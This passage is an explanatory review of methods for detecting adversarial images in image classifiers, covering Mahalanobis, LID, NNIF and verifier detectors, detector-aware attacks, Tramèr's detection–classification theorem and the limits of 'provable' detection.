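These equations let clean images of one class vary along only one of the nine independent directions that can affect the probabilities. An attacker who moves an image towards another class will usually violate some of the equations on the way and enter a region with few clean images. However, training satisfies the equations only approximately, and they don't restrict the layer's directions outside those nine.

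The disadvantage is that the defender has to retrain the classifier, which an activation detector avoids.

### Head-to-head results

Lee and colleagues compared three methods, each ending in a logistic regression, on a 34-layer ResNet. One method combines kernel density with the probability of the top class. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10, first with the regression trained on the attack being tested and then with it trained only on FGSM.

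| Attack | Kernel density | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.823 → 0.162 | 0.963 → 0.954 | 0.996 → 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.811 → 0.768 | 0.885 → 0.719 | 0.916 → 0.781 |
| CW | 0.559 → 0.563 | 0.822 → 0.775 | 0.958 → 0.939 |

Mahalanobis distance performs best throughout. The 0.162 means that the kernel-density detector, after training on FGSM, usually scored BIM images as less suspicious than clean ones. BIM can push images deep into the wrong class, where density and confidence are both high, so a rule that treats low values as suspicious would score them as less suspicious.

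The introduction to Lee and colleagues' paper describes the 95.8% for CW as a detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate, but the results section and table give it as an AUC, a much less demanding measure. If the scores for clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.958 would correspond to a detection rate of about 79% at that false-positive rate.

*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) repeated the comparison with six attacks and added a new method, NNIF. For each image, NNIF estimates which training images most helped the classifier reach its prediction, then measures how close they are to the image in activation space. They tend to be among the nearest neighbours of a clean image but are often far from an adversarial one. A logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial images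 makes the final decision.

Cohen and colleagues also included DkNN, which checks whether an image's nearest neighbours have the predicted label. DkNN used only the penultimate layer, while the other methods used all layers. EAD is a variant of CW that also limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Each cell gives the AUC on CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100.

| Attack | DkNN | LID | Mahalanobis | NNIF |
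|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.878 → 0.937 | 0.982 → 0.923 | 0.998 → 0.999 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| JSMA | 0.954 → 0.835 | 0.957 → 0.786 | 0.996 → 0.964 | 0.995 → 0.975 |
| DeepFool | 0.958 → 0.767 | 0.958 → 0.516 | 0.975 → 0.621 | 0.993 → 0.772 |
| CW | 0.969 → 0.938 | 0.978 → 0.678 | 0.965 → 0.744 | 0.995 → 0.965 |
| PGD | 0.868 → 0.738 | 0.932 → 0.737 | 0.947 → 0.785 | 0.983 → 0.966 |
| EAD | 0.852 → 0.784 | 0.835 → 0.511 | 0.894 → 0.629 | 0.951 → 0.749 |
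| Average | 0.913 → 0.833 | 0.940 → 0.692 | 0.962 → 0.790 | 0.986 → 0.904 |

On CIFAR-100, LID detects DeepFool and EAD images barely better than chance, and Mahalanobis distance does only a little better. This is likely because CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten, so an altered image has more class means to land near, and the classifier separates the classes less cleanly (its accuracy is 68%, compared with 92% on CIFAR-10). Mahalanobis distance still detects FGSM images almost perfectly, so a test that used only FGSM would not have revealed this weakness.

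The size of the drop varies between experiments. For DeepFool on CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues report an AUC of 0.853 for Mahalanobis distance, while Cohen and colleagues report 0.621. Both groups used a 34-layer ResNet and around 1,000 original images to train the logistic regression, so those choices don't explain the gap, but differences in the attack settings might.

NNIF is the most accurate of the four methods on average, but it is very slow. Training it requires an influence estimate for every pair of training and validation images, and checking a new image requires one for each training image. Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images so that they could finish their tests.

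### When the training attack is the wrong one

Cohen and colleagues also trained the logistic regressions on FGSM and tested them on the other five attacks. The table gives the average AUC over those five attacks on CIFAR-10, which shows how much these methods depend on their final learned step.

| Method | Layers | Trained on the tested attack | Trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Penultimate | 0.922 | 0.921 |
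| LID | All | 0.932 | 0.849 |
| Mahalanobis | Penultimate | 0.941 | 0.888 |
| Mahalanobis | All | 0.955 | 0.840 |
| NNIF | Penultimate | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| NNIF | All | 0.983 | 0.817 |

Using more layers improves detection when the defender knows the attack, though only slightly in Armenta's comparison. It hurts when the defender has trained on a different attack, because the extra inputs let the logistic regression fit the training attack, FGSM, more closely, with weights that don't suit other attacks. A trained activation detector has the same problem.

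With LID from one layer, the logistic regression has a single input, so it can't change the ranking of the images except by reversing it. The AUCs for JSMA, DeepFool and CW are therefore identical regardless of the training attack. Mahalanobis distance from one layer still does worse when tuned on a different attack, because the defender also has to choose ε, the size of the pixel change. The best ε for FGSM was 20 times the best ε for CW. On CW images, the AUC was 0.970 after tuning on CW and 0.896 after tuning on FGSM. The single-layer Mahalanobis score therefore needs no attack data only if the defender leaves out the pixel change or sets its size without adversarial images.

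### Comparisons from 2026

In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (July 2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues try to improve the covariance estimate. A few odd images in the clean set can distort an ordinary average, so one version of their method fits the model to the most tightly grouped subset of the images. Another version keeps every image but ignores individual activations that look wrong. Both give each class its own covariance matrix, which is the entry-by-entry product of a matrix shared by all classes and one specific to that class. To make the estimation manageable, they first reduce the number of dimensions with a random projection.

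The new method matched or beat LID and the detector from Lee and colleagues in easier tests, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10. It did worse than Lee and colleagues' detector in harder tests, such as CW and DeepFool on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because covariance estimates become unstable when there are many classes and dimensions. This suggests that sharing one covariance matrix across classes, though crude, is sensible when each class has few images.

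*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) compares Mahalanobis distance with a much simpler test on medical images. The test adds faint random noise to an image eight times and takes the median change in the classifier's output. It flags the image if that change is more than twice the standard deviation of the changes seen in clean images. Like feature squeezing, the test relies on attacks being more fragile than genuine image content.

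Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested three classifiers on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, each with two classes. The noise test detected an average of 94.8% of successful adversarial images over four attacks, with 3.0% false positives. Its lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs. They report that Mahalanobis distance was less accurate and raised more false alarms on every classifier, but they give no figures for it. Their Mahalanobis detector used three layers of the two convolutional networks and only one layer of the vision transformer.

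None of these four studies includes a small detector trained directly on penultimate activations. Lee and colleagues compare Mahalanobis distance with kernel density and LID, and Cohen and colleagues add DkNN and NNIF. Zhang and colleagues use LID and Lee and colleagues' method, while the medical study uses only Mahalanobis distance.

The closest indirect comparison is for CW attacks on CIFAR-10. Using only the penultimate layer, Cohen and colleagues' four methods were 90.7% to 93.5% accurate, and Mahalanobis distance was the least accurate. Steinberg and Munro's detector scored 87.0% with one network, but it used activations from a network that the attacker had not targeted and was tested on a stronger version of CW, so the difference is weak evidence about which kind of detector is better.

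## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

An activation detector trained only on static attacks usually fails against an attacker who can compute its score and tries to lower it. Training on detector-aware attacks helps, but in a November 2026 test more than half of the successful adversarial images still got past a detector trained this way. Very high detection rates against a fully informed attacker are also doubtful on theoretical grounds, because they would imply an unusually robust classifier.

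### Training on detector-aware attacks

Metzen and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 detector against an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector while changing each pixel value by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale. They varied σ, the weight given to evading the detector rather than fooling the classifier, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to 50%. The same attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 91.3% to below 30%, so the attacker could evade the detector and still fool the classifier on most images.

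They then trained a second detector against this kind of attack. They altered about half the images in each batch during training, with a random σ each time, instead of preparing a fixed set of adversarial images. The detector and the attack keep adapting to each other in this setup, which could have kept training from converging, but it converged without careful tuning. The new detector was more than 70% accurate at every value of σ.

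Metzen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the improvement. There may be fewer images that fool both networks, or such images may be scattered so irregularly that a gradient-based attack has trouble finding them. Only a reduction in their number would protect against an attacker who searches in some other way. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack. The perturbation budget was also small, at an eighth of the 8/255 used in the newer tests below.

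### Small detectors and a full-sized verifier

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked five detectors, each time aiming the attack at that detector's own score. Four of them are simple:

- a logistic regression on hidden activations
- a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores how activations vary together
- an energy score, computed from all the logits
- the probability of the top class

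The fifth is their own "verifier", a second image classifier the same size as the protected one. It starts as a copy of the protected classifier and then trains on detector-aware adversarial images labelled with their original classes. If the protected classifier labels an image "dog", the suspicion score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to "dog". An altered cat image gets a high score if the verifier still recognises it as a cat.

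The main tests used an 18-layer ResNet and an L∞ budget of 8/255. For each test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept 1,000 adversarial images (100 for each of ten classes) that the classifier had labelled as a wrong class chosen in advance. Each cell gives the AUC, then the bypass rate, averaged over three training runs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.030, 98.0% | 0.083, 98.6% | 0.370, 100% |
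| Diagonal Mahalanobis | 0.006, 100% | 0.162, 97.0% | 0.118, 99.7% |
| Energy | 0.019, 99.3% | 0.070, 97.0% | 0.012, 99.9% |
| Top-class probability | 0.027, 99.4% | 0.091, 97.2% | 0.016, 99.9% |
| Verifier | 0.791, 57.2% | 0.808, 56.9% | 0.799, 51.3% |

An AUC as low as 0.030 means that the attack pushed the logistic regression's scores for adversarial images well below those for ordinary photographs, rather than just making the two hard to tell apart. Li and Li warned in 2016 that an attacker can freely change activations that hardly affect the label.

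On STL-10, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.370, much higher than on the other datasets, yet it missed every adversarial image. Many of those images scored higher than some clean ones, but none reached the threshold.

The verifier did far better than the simple detectors, but it still accepted most of the adversarial images. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate instead of 5%, it caught only 21.5% of them on CIFAR-10.

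### What made the verifier better

The verifier has about 11 million parameters, over 200 times as many as Steinberg and Munro's small detector, but its size alone does not explain its advantage. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out the training on detector-aware attacks, the CIFAR-10 verifier's AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.010 and its bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. It then did no better than the simple scores. The experiment doesn't show whether a small detector with the same training would match the verifier, although Metzen and colleagues' result suggests that such training can help smaller networks.

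Signature-guided training, which gives the paper its subtitle, did not improve detection. A signature is a set of up to 256 activations that best distinguish genuine images of a class from adversarial images aimed at it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the signatures to make the verifier's training images produce activations like those of the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the verifier had a higher AUC without this guidance (0.832 vs. 0.791) and a lower bypass rate (51.1% vs. 57.2%). The guidance did make the verifier more accurate on clean images.

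Training on attacks lowers the verifier's accuracy somewhat. On the same 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, it classified 85.7% correctly, while the protected classifier got 93.4%. This doesn't change the system's labels, which still come from the protected classifier. However, the system has to run two full networks on every image.

### When the attack changes

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the verifier only on PGD, then tested it on PGD and two other L∞ attacks. One was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The other starts from AutoAttack images and refines them with PGD. The CIFAR-10 bypass rates for all three were between 57.1% and 57.5%. This is only modest evidence that the verifier works against unfamiliar attacks, because all three use similar steps and the same budget.

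An L2 version of CW with a budget of 3.0 gave very different results:

| Dataset | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.645 | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 0.715 | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 0.879 | 62.0% | 37.6% |

The size of the budget may explain much of this, though the paper presents it as a limit on robustness across types of perturbation. On images as small as those in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, an L2 budget of 3.0 allows much larger changes than the verifier trained on. STL-10 photographs are originally 96 by 96 pixels. At that size, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 5.2, so a budget of 3.0 is tighter. That would explain why the verifier did better against CW than against PGD on STL-10. The system took about four times as long per image on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, so the test probably used the larger images.

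### Other tests with higher scores

Vashagh and Razavi-Far got much higher scores in other detector-aware tests. Their adapted GraphRectify detectors averaged an AUC of 0.877 over all datasets and 0.915 on CIFAR-10. Detectors trained from scratch on the new classifier averaged 0.897 on CIFAR-10, so adaptation is not the main reason for the high scores. All of these detectors trained on static PGD images, the kind of training that had failed in Metzen and colleagues' test.

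Both studies used an L∞ budget of 8/255, but they differ in several other ways:

| | Verifier study | GraphRectify study |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A particular wrong class | Any wrong class |
| Adversarial images tested | Only those that reached the chosen class | The classifier still labelled about 9% correctly |
| Steps in the L∞ attacks | 80 | 1, 20, 40 or 100 |
| Input to the activation detector | Activations, to a logistic regression | Four stages of feature maps, to a graph network |
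| Measures | AUC, detection rates, bypass rate | AUC, accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |

The GraphRectify attacks also gave fixed, equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. This balance matters, since Metzen and colleagues' static detector was close to guessing at some values of σ and did better at others. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown.

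GraphRectify's average AUC rose with the number of attack steps, from 0.836 for one step to 0.874 for 20, 0.885 for 40 and 0.912 for 100. This suggests that the attacks were weaker than they could have been, since extra steps used to evade the detector should have lowered the AUC. The longer attacks may have mostly targeted the classifier, although the attacks differ in other ways too.

GraphRectify and the verifier are about equally accurate at the thresholds tested, despite the gap in AUC. GraphRectify's accuracy is 70.8%, and the verifier's false-positive and bypass rates over the three datasets correspond to an accuracy of about 70% on a balanced set. The simple logistic regression is still far behind, at just under 50% on CIFAR-10.

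A third test, of the detector for CLIP-style models, gave intermediate results. On CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured AUCs between 0.989 and 0.999 against static PGD, CW and Flow attacks, using one of their image encoders. The AUCs fell to 0.824, 0.786 and 0.769 against detector-aware versions of these attacks, with a nearly identical encoder. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUC of 0.693 in the same test, while the diagonal version in the verifier study had an AUC of 0.006. A detector's score under a detector-aware attack therefore means little without the details of the attack.

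### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Experiments can only show how well a detector works against the attacks that someone tried. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) asks what would follow if a detector worked against every possible attack that changes an image by no more than a set amount.

Treat the classifier and detector as one system f, which either labels an image or rejects it. Take a clean image x with the correct label y. The system is robust on x at distance ε if two conditions hold:

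1. f labels x itself as y.
2. For every image x̂ within distance ε of x, f either rejects x̂ or labels it y.

The **robust error with detection** is the share of clean images on which f is not robust. The first condition prevents a system from scoring well by rejecting everything. An ordinary classifier can't reject, so its **robust error** at distance ε is the share of clean images with at least one wrongly labelled image within that distance, including the clean image itself.

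**Theorem.** If f's robust error with detection is β at distance ε, we can use f to build an ordinary classifier g whose robust error is at most β at distance ε/2.

Given an image x̂, the classifier g first runs f. If f gives a label, g returns it. If f rejects x̂, g searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and returns the label f gives that image. If there is none, g guesses.

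**Proof.** Take any clean image x on which f is robust at distance ε, and any altered version x̂ within ε/2 of x.

Suppose first that f accepts x̂. Since x̂ is within ε of x, f must label it y, so g is correct.

Now suppose that f rejects x̂. The search will find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts x. The search may instead find some other accepted image x′. By the triangle inequality,

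d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also within ε of x. Since f accepts x′ and is robust on x, it must label x′ as y, and g is correct again.

Thus g is robust at distance ε/2 on every clean image where f is robust at distance ε, and its robust error is at most β. ∎

For example, suppose that images lie on a line, with a clean cat at 0 and a clean dog at 10. The system labels everything from −1 to 1 "cat" and everything from 9 to 11 "dog", and it rejects everything else. It is robust at distance 8, because moving the cat by up to 8 never reaches the dog region, and moving the dog by up to 8 never reaches the cat region. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the system rejects it. The new classifier then searches from 0 to 8, where the only accepted images are cats, so it answers "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 6, the classifier searches from 2 to 10, where the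 only accepted images are dogs, so it wrongly answers "dog". This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only guarantees a correct answer when the image moves by up to 4.

Error-correcting codes have a similar property. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct about half as many, because its valid messages are far enough apart that a message with that few errors is still closest to the original.

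The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier with a robust error of β at distance ε/2, one can build a detector with a robust error with detection of at most β at distance ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any other image within ε/2 of it. An altered image x̂ within ε of a clean image x has a midpoint within ε/2 of both. If the detector accepts x̂, the midpoint has the same label as x̂. If the classifier is also robust on x, that label is the correct one, y. The detector may reject many clean images, since the same rule applies to them.

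### Checking detection claims

The theorem can be used to check a detection claim against known results for robust classifiers. Tramèr gives the example of a system that is 90% robust with detection on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 8/255. Such a system would imply that a slow classifier exists that is 90% robust at 4/255, while the best classifier in 2021 trained without extra data was about 79% robust at that distance.

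To apply the check to published detectors, Tramèr used the bound

robust error with detection ≤ false-positive rate + miss rate + classifier's ordinary error.

The published results for 12 of 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The table shows four of those 12, and its last two columns refer to half the detector's budget.

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best known classifier |
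|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |

Most of the 14 papers had tested only static attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. The table therefore shows that interpreting a high detection rate on static attacks as robustness against all attacks leads to an implausible conclusion, not that the original measurements were wrong. Later re-evaluations with stronger attacks broke many of these detectors.

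The verifier's results pass the same check. On CIFAR-10, its measured false-positive rate of 5.6%, its bypass rate of 57.2% and the classifier's error of 7.0% add up to about 70%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 30% at 4/255. This is far below the 79% that Tramèr cites for classifiers. By the converse theorem, such a classifier could in principle yield a better detector than the verifier, though that detector would be slow and would reject more clean images.

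### Why the slowness matters

The classifier in the proof is impractical. Whenever f rejects an image, g has to search a region with thousands of dimensions for an image that f accepts. No known method can do this reliably in a reasonable time when f is a deep network. The theorem therefore allows for a fast, robust detector to exist even if no fast classifier has the corresponding robustness.

Whether a strong detection claim is still suspicious depends on what limits robust classifiers. If the limit is computing time, a slow classifier might well be much more robust than the fast ones in use, and the claim would be less surprising. Tramèr argues that the limit is more likely to be data. Building g requires no more training images than building f did, so a strong detector would imply a breakthrough in getting robustness from the same data.

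Some evidence supports this view. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in an artificial task with bell-curve data, a more robust classifier needs more examples however much computing power is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is extending that robustness to new images. Neither result proves that unlimited computing time would be useless for real photographs, and Tramèr says the question is open. The case against strong detection claims therefore rests on this unproven judgement about data as well as on the proven theorem.

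Systems with mathematically certified robustness fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at an L∞ distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255. Detection therefore has an advantage, since it covers about twice the distance at the same accuracy.

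### Can secrecy protect the detector?

Attackers may not have access to the detector, since a system can keep the detector's output internal, as Metzen and colleagues note. Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule out this protection, because under its definition a system fails on a clean image if any nearby alteration gets through, even one that no attacker could find without inside knowledge.

Secrecy is hard to maintain, though, if the system acts on the detector's output. If it rejects flagged images, users can learn from each rejection that the detector flagged the image. As Vashagh and Razavi-Far note, some attacks need only a model's decisions, not its gradients or parameters. Secrecy gives stronger protection if the detector only alerts the system's operators privately, but the adversarial image may then take effect before anyone responds.

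*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests its detector against an attacker who knows everything about the design except a secret list of random bits, one per pixel value. The detection rate against this attacker was between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. On static attacks such as PGD, CW and AutoAttack, the detector was 97% to 98% accurate on CIFAR-10, so knowing the design helped the attacker only moderately. The paper gives no result for an attacker who also knows the bits.

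### Does a detector at least raise the attacker's cost?

As Metzen and colleagues point out, adding a detector can't make a successful attack easier, because the images that fool both the classifier and the detector are a subset of those that fool the classifier.

In the reported tests, attackers often needed little extra effort to evade the detector. The verifier study measured bypass rates only on images that had already fooled the classifier. At a bypass rate of 57%, an attacker needs on average fewer than two such images to get one past the verifier, if each has an independent chance. At 98%, the first one almost always works. Attacks designed to evade the detector also still fooled the classifier, with between 96.4% and nearly 100% of them reaching the wrong class the attacker had chosen.

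The attacker risks more if being caught has consequences, such as a blocked account. But the verifier also flags about one clean image in twenty, so a system that punished users for a single flag would punish many innocent users.

### What does "provable" detection cover?

*Provable Adversarial Detection* claims the first guarantees of when detection must succeed. Its method compares an image's usual vector of hidden activations with a copy of the image in which every pixel value is rounded to a prime number. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether its value is rounded down or up. For example, a pixel value of 0.38 is treated as 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it becomes either 0.37 or 0.41.

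For each version, the method finds the nearest clean images. It then compares the two groups using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the distances between points in one group differ from those in the other. The idea is that an attack moves the activations a long way but changes the rounded image much less, so the two groups no longer match.

The central theorem concerns the gap between the mismatch for a clean image, G_clean, and for its altered version, G_adv. With high probability,

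|G_adv − G_clean| ≥ τ, where τ = max(L_adv − U_clean, L_clean − U_adv, 0).

L and U are lower and upper bounds on each mismatch. Suppose the clean mismatch must lie between 1 and 3 and the adversarial one between 5 and 8. Then τ = 5 − 3 = 2, and a threshold of 4 separates the two ranges. A further result shows that if τ is positive and the estimated mismatch is usually within τ/3 of the true one, a threshold halfway between the ranges rarely misclassifies an image.

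The guarantee depends on τ being positive. If the adversarial mismatch could be anywhere from 2 to 8, the two ranges would overlap and τ would be 0. The theorem would then guarantee only that the gap is at least zero, which is true of any two numbers. It therefore doesn't establish that every adversarial image is detectable.

It is also limited in other ways:

- It covers alterations with a limited L∞ size.
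- It applies to an image's nearest neighbours, while the actual detector also compares the image with cluster centres from the whole dataset.
- It applies to a threshold on one mismatch score, while the actual detector is a support vector machine that combines six scores.
- Some of the supporting bounds assume that the altered image keeps the same nearest neighbours as the original, although a successful attack is likely to move its activations towards another class.
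- The bounds for the rounded images hold with high probability over a random choice of secret bits. They don't cover an attacker who learns the bits and then chooses the alteration.

The paper's derivation also doesn't establish that τ grows with the number of pixels and the square of the budget. It relies on an assumption that limits how far, on average, an alteration can move the activations. This upper limit can't ensure that the activations move far enough for the detector to catch the alteration, and an attacker who knows about the detector would look for the alterations that move them least.

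The experiments also suggest that the guarantee is often too weak to explain the detector's accuracy. With only the nearest-neighbour scores, which the theory covers, the detector's accuracy on four static attacks was 62.5–76.2%. Adding the scores based on cluster centres, which the theory does not yet cover, raised it to 97.0–98.0%.

A certified detector of the kind Tramèr discusses gives a stronger guarantee, one that covers every alteration within the budget, whatever the attacker knows. However, the one described above could guarantee a correct label or a rejection for only 37% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255.
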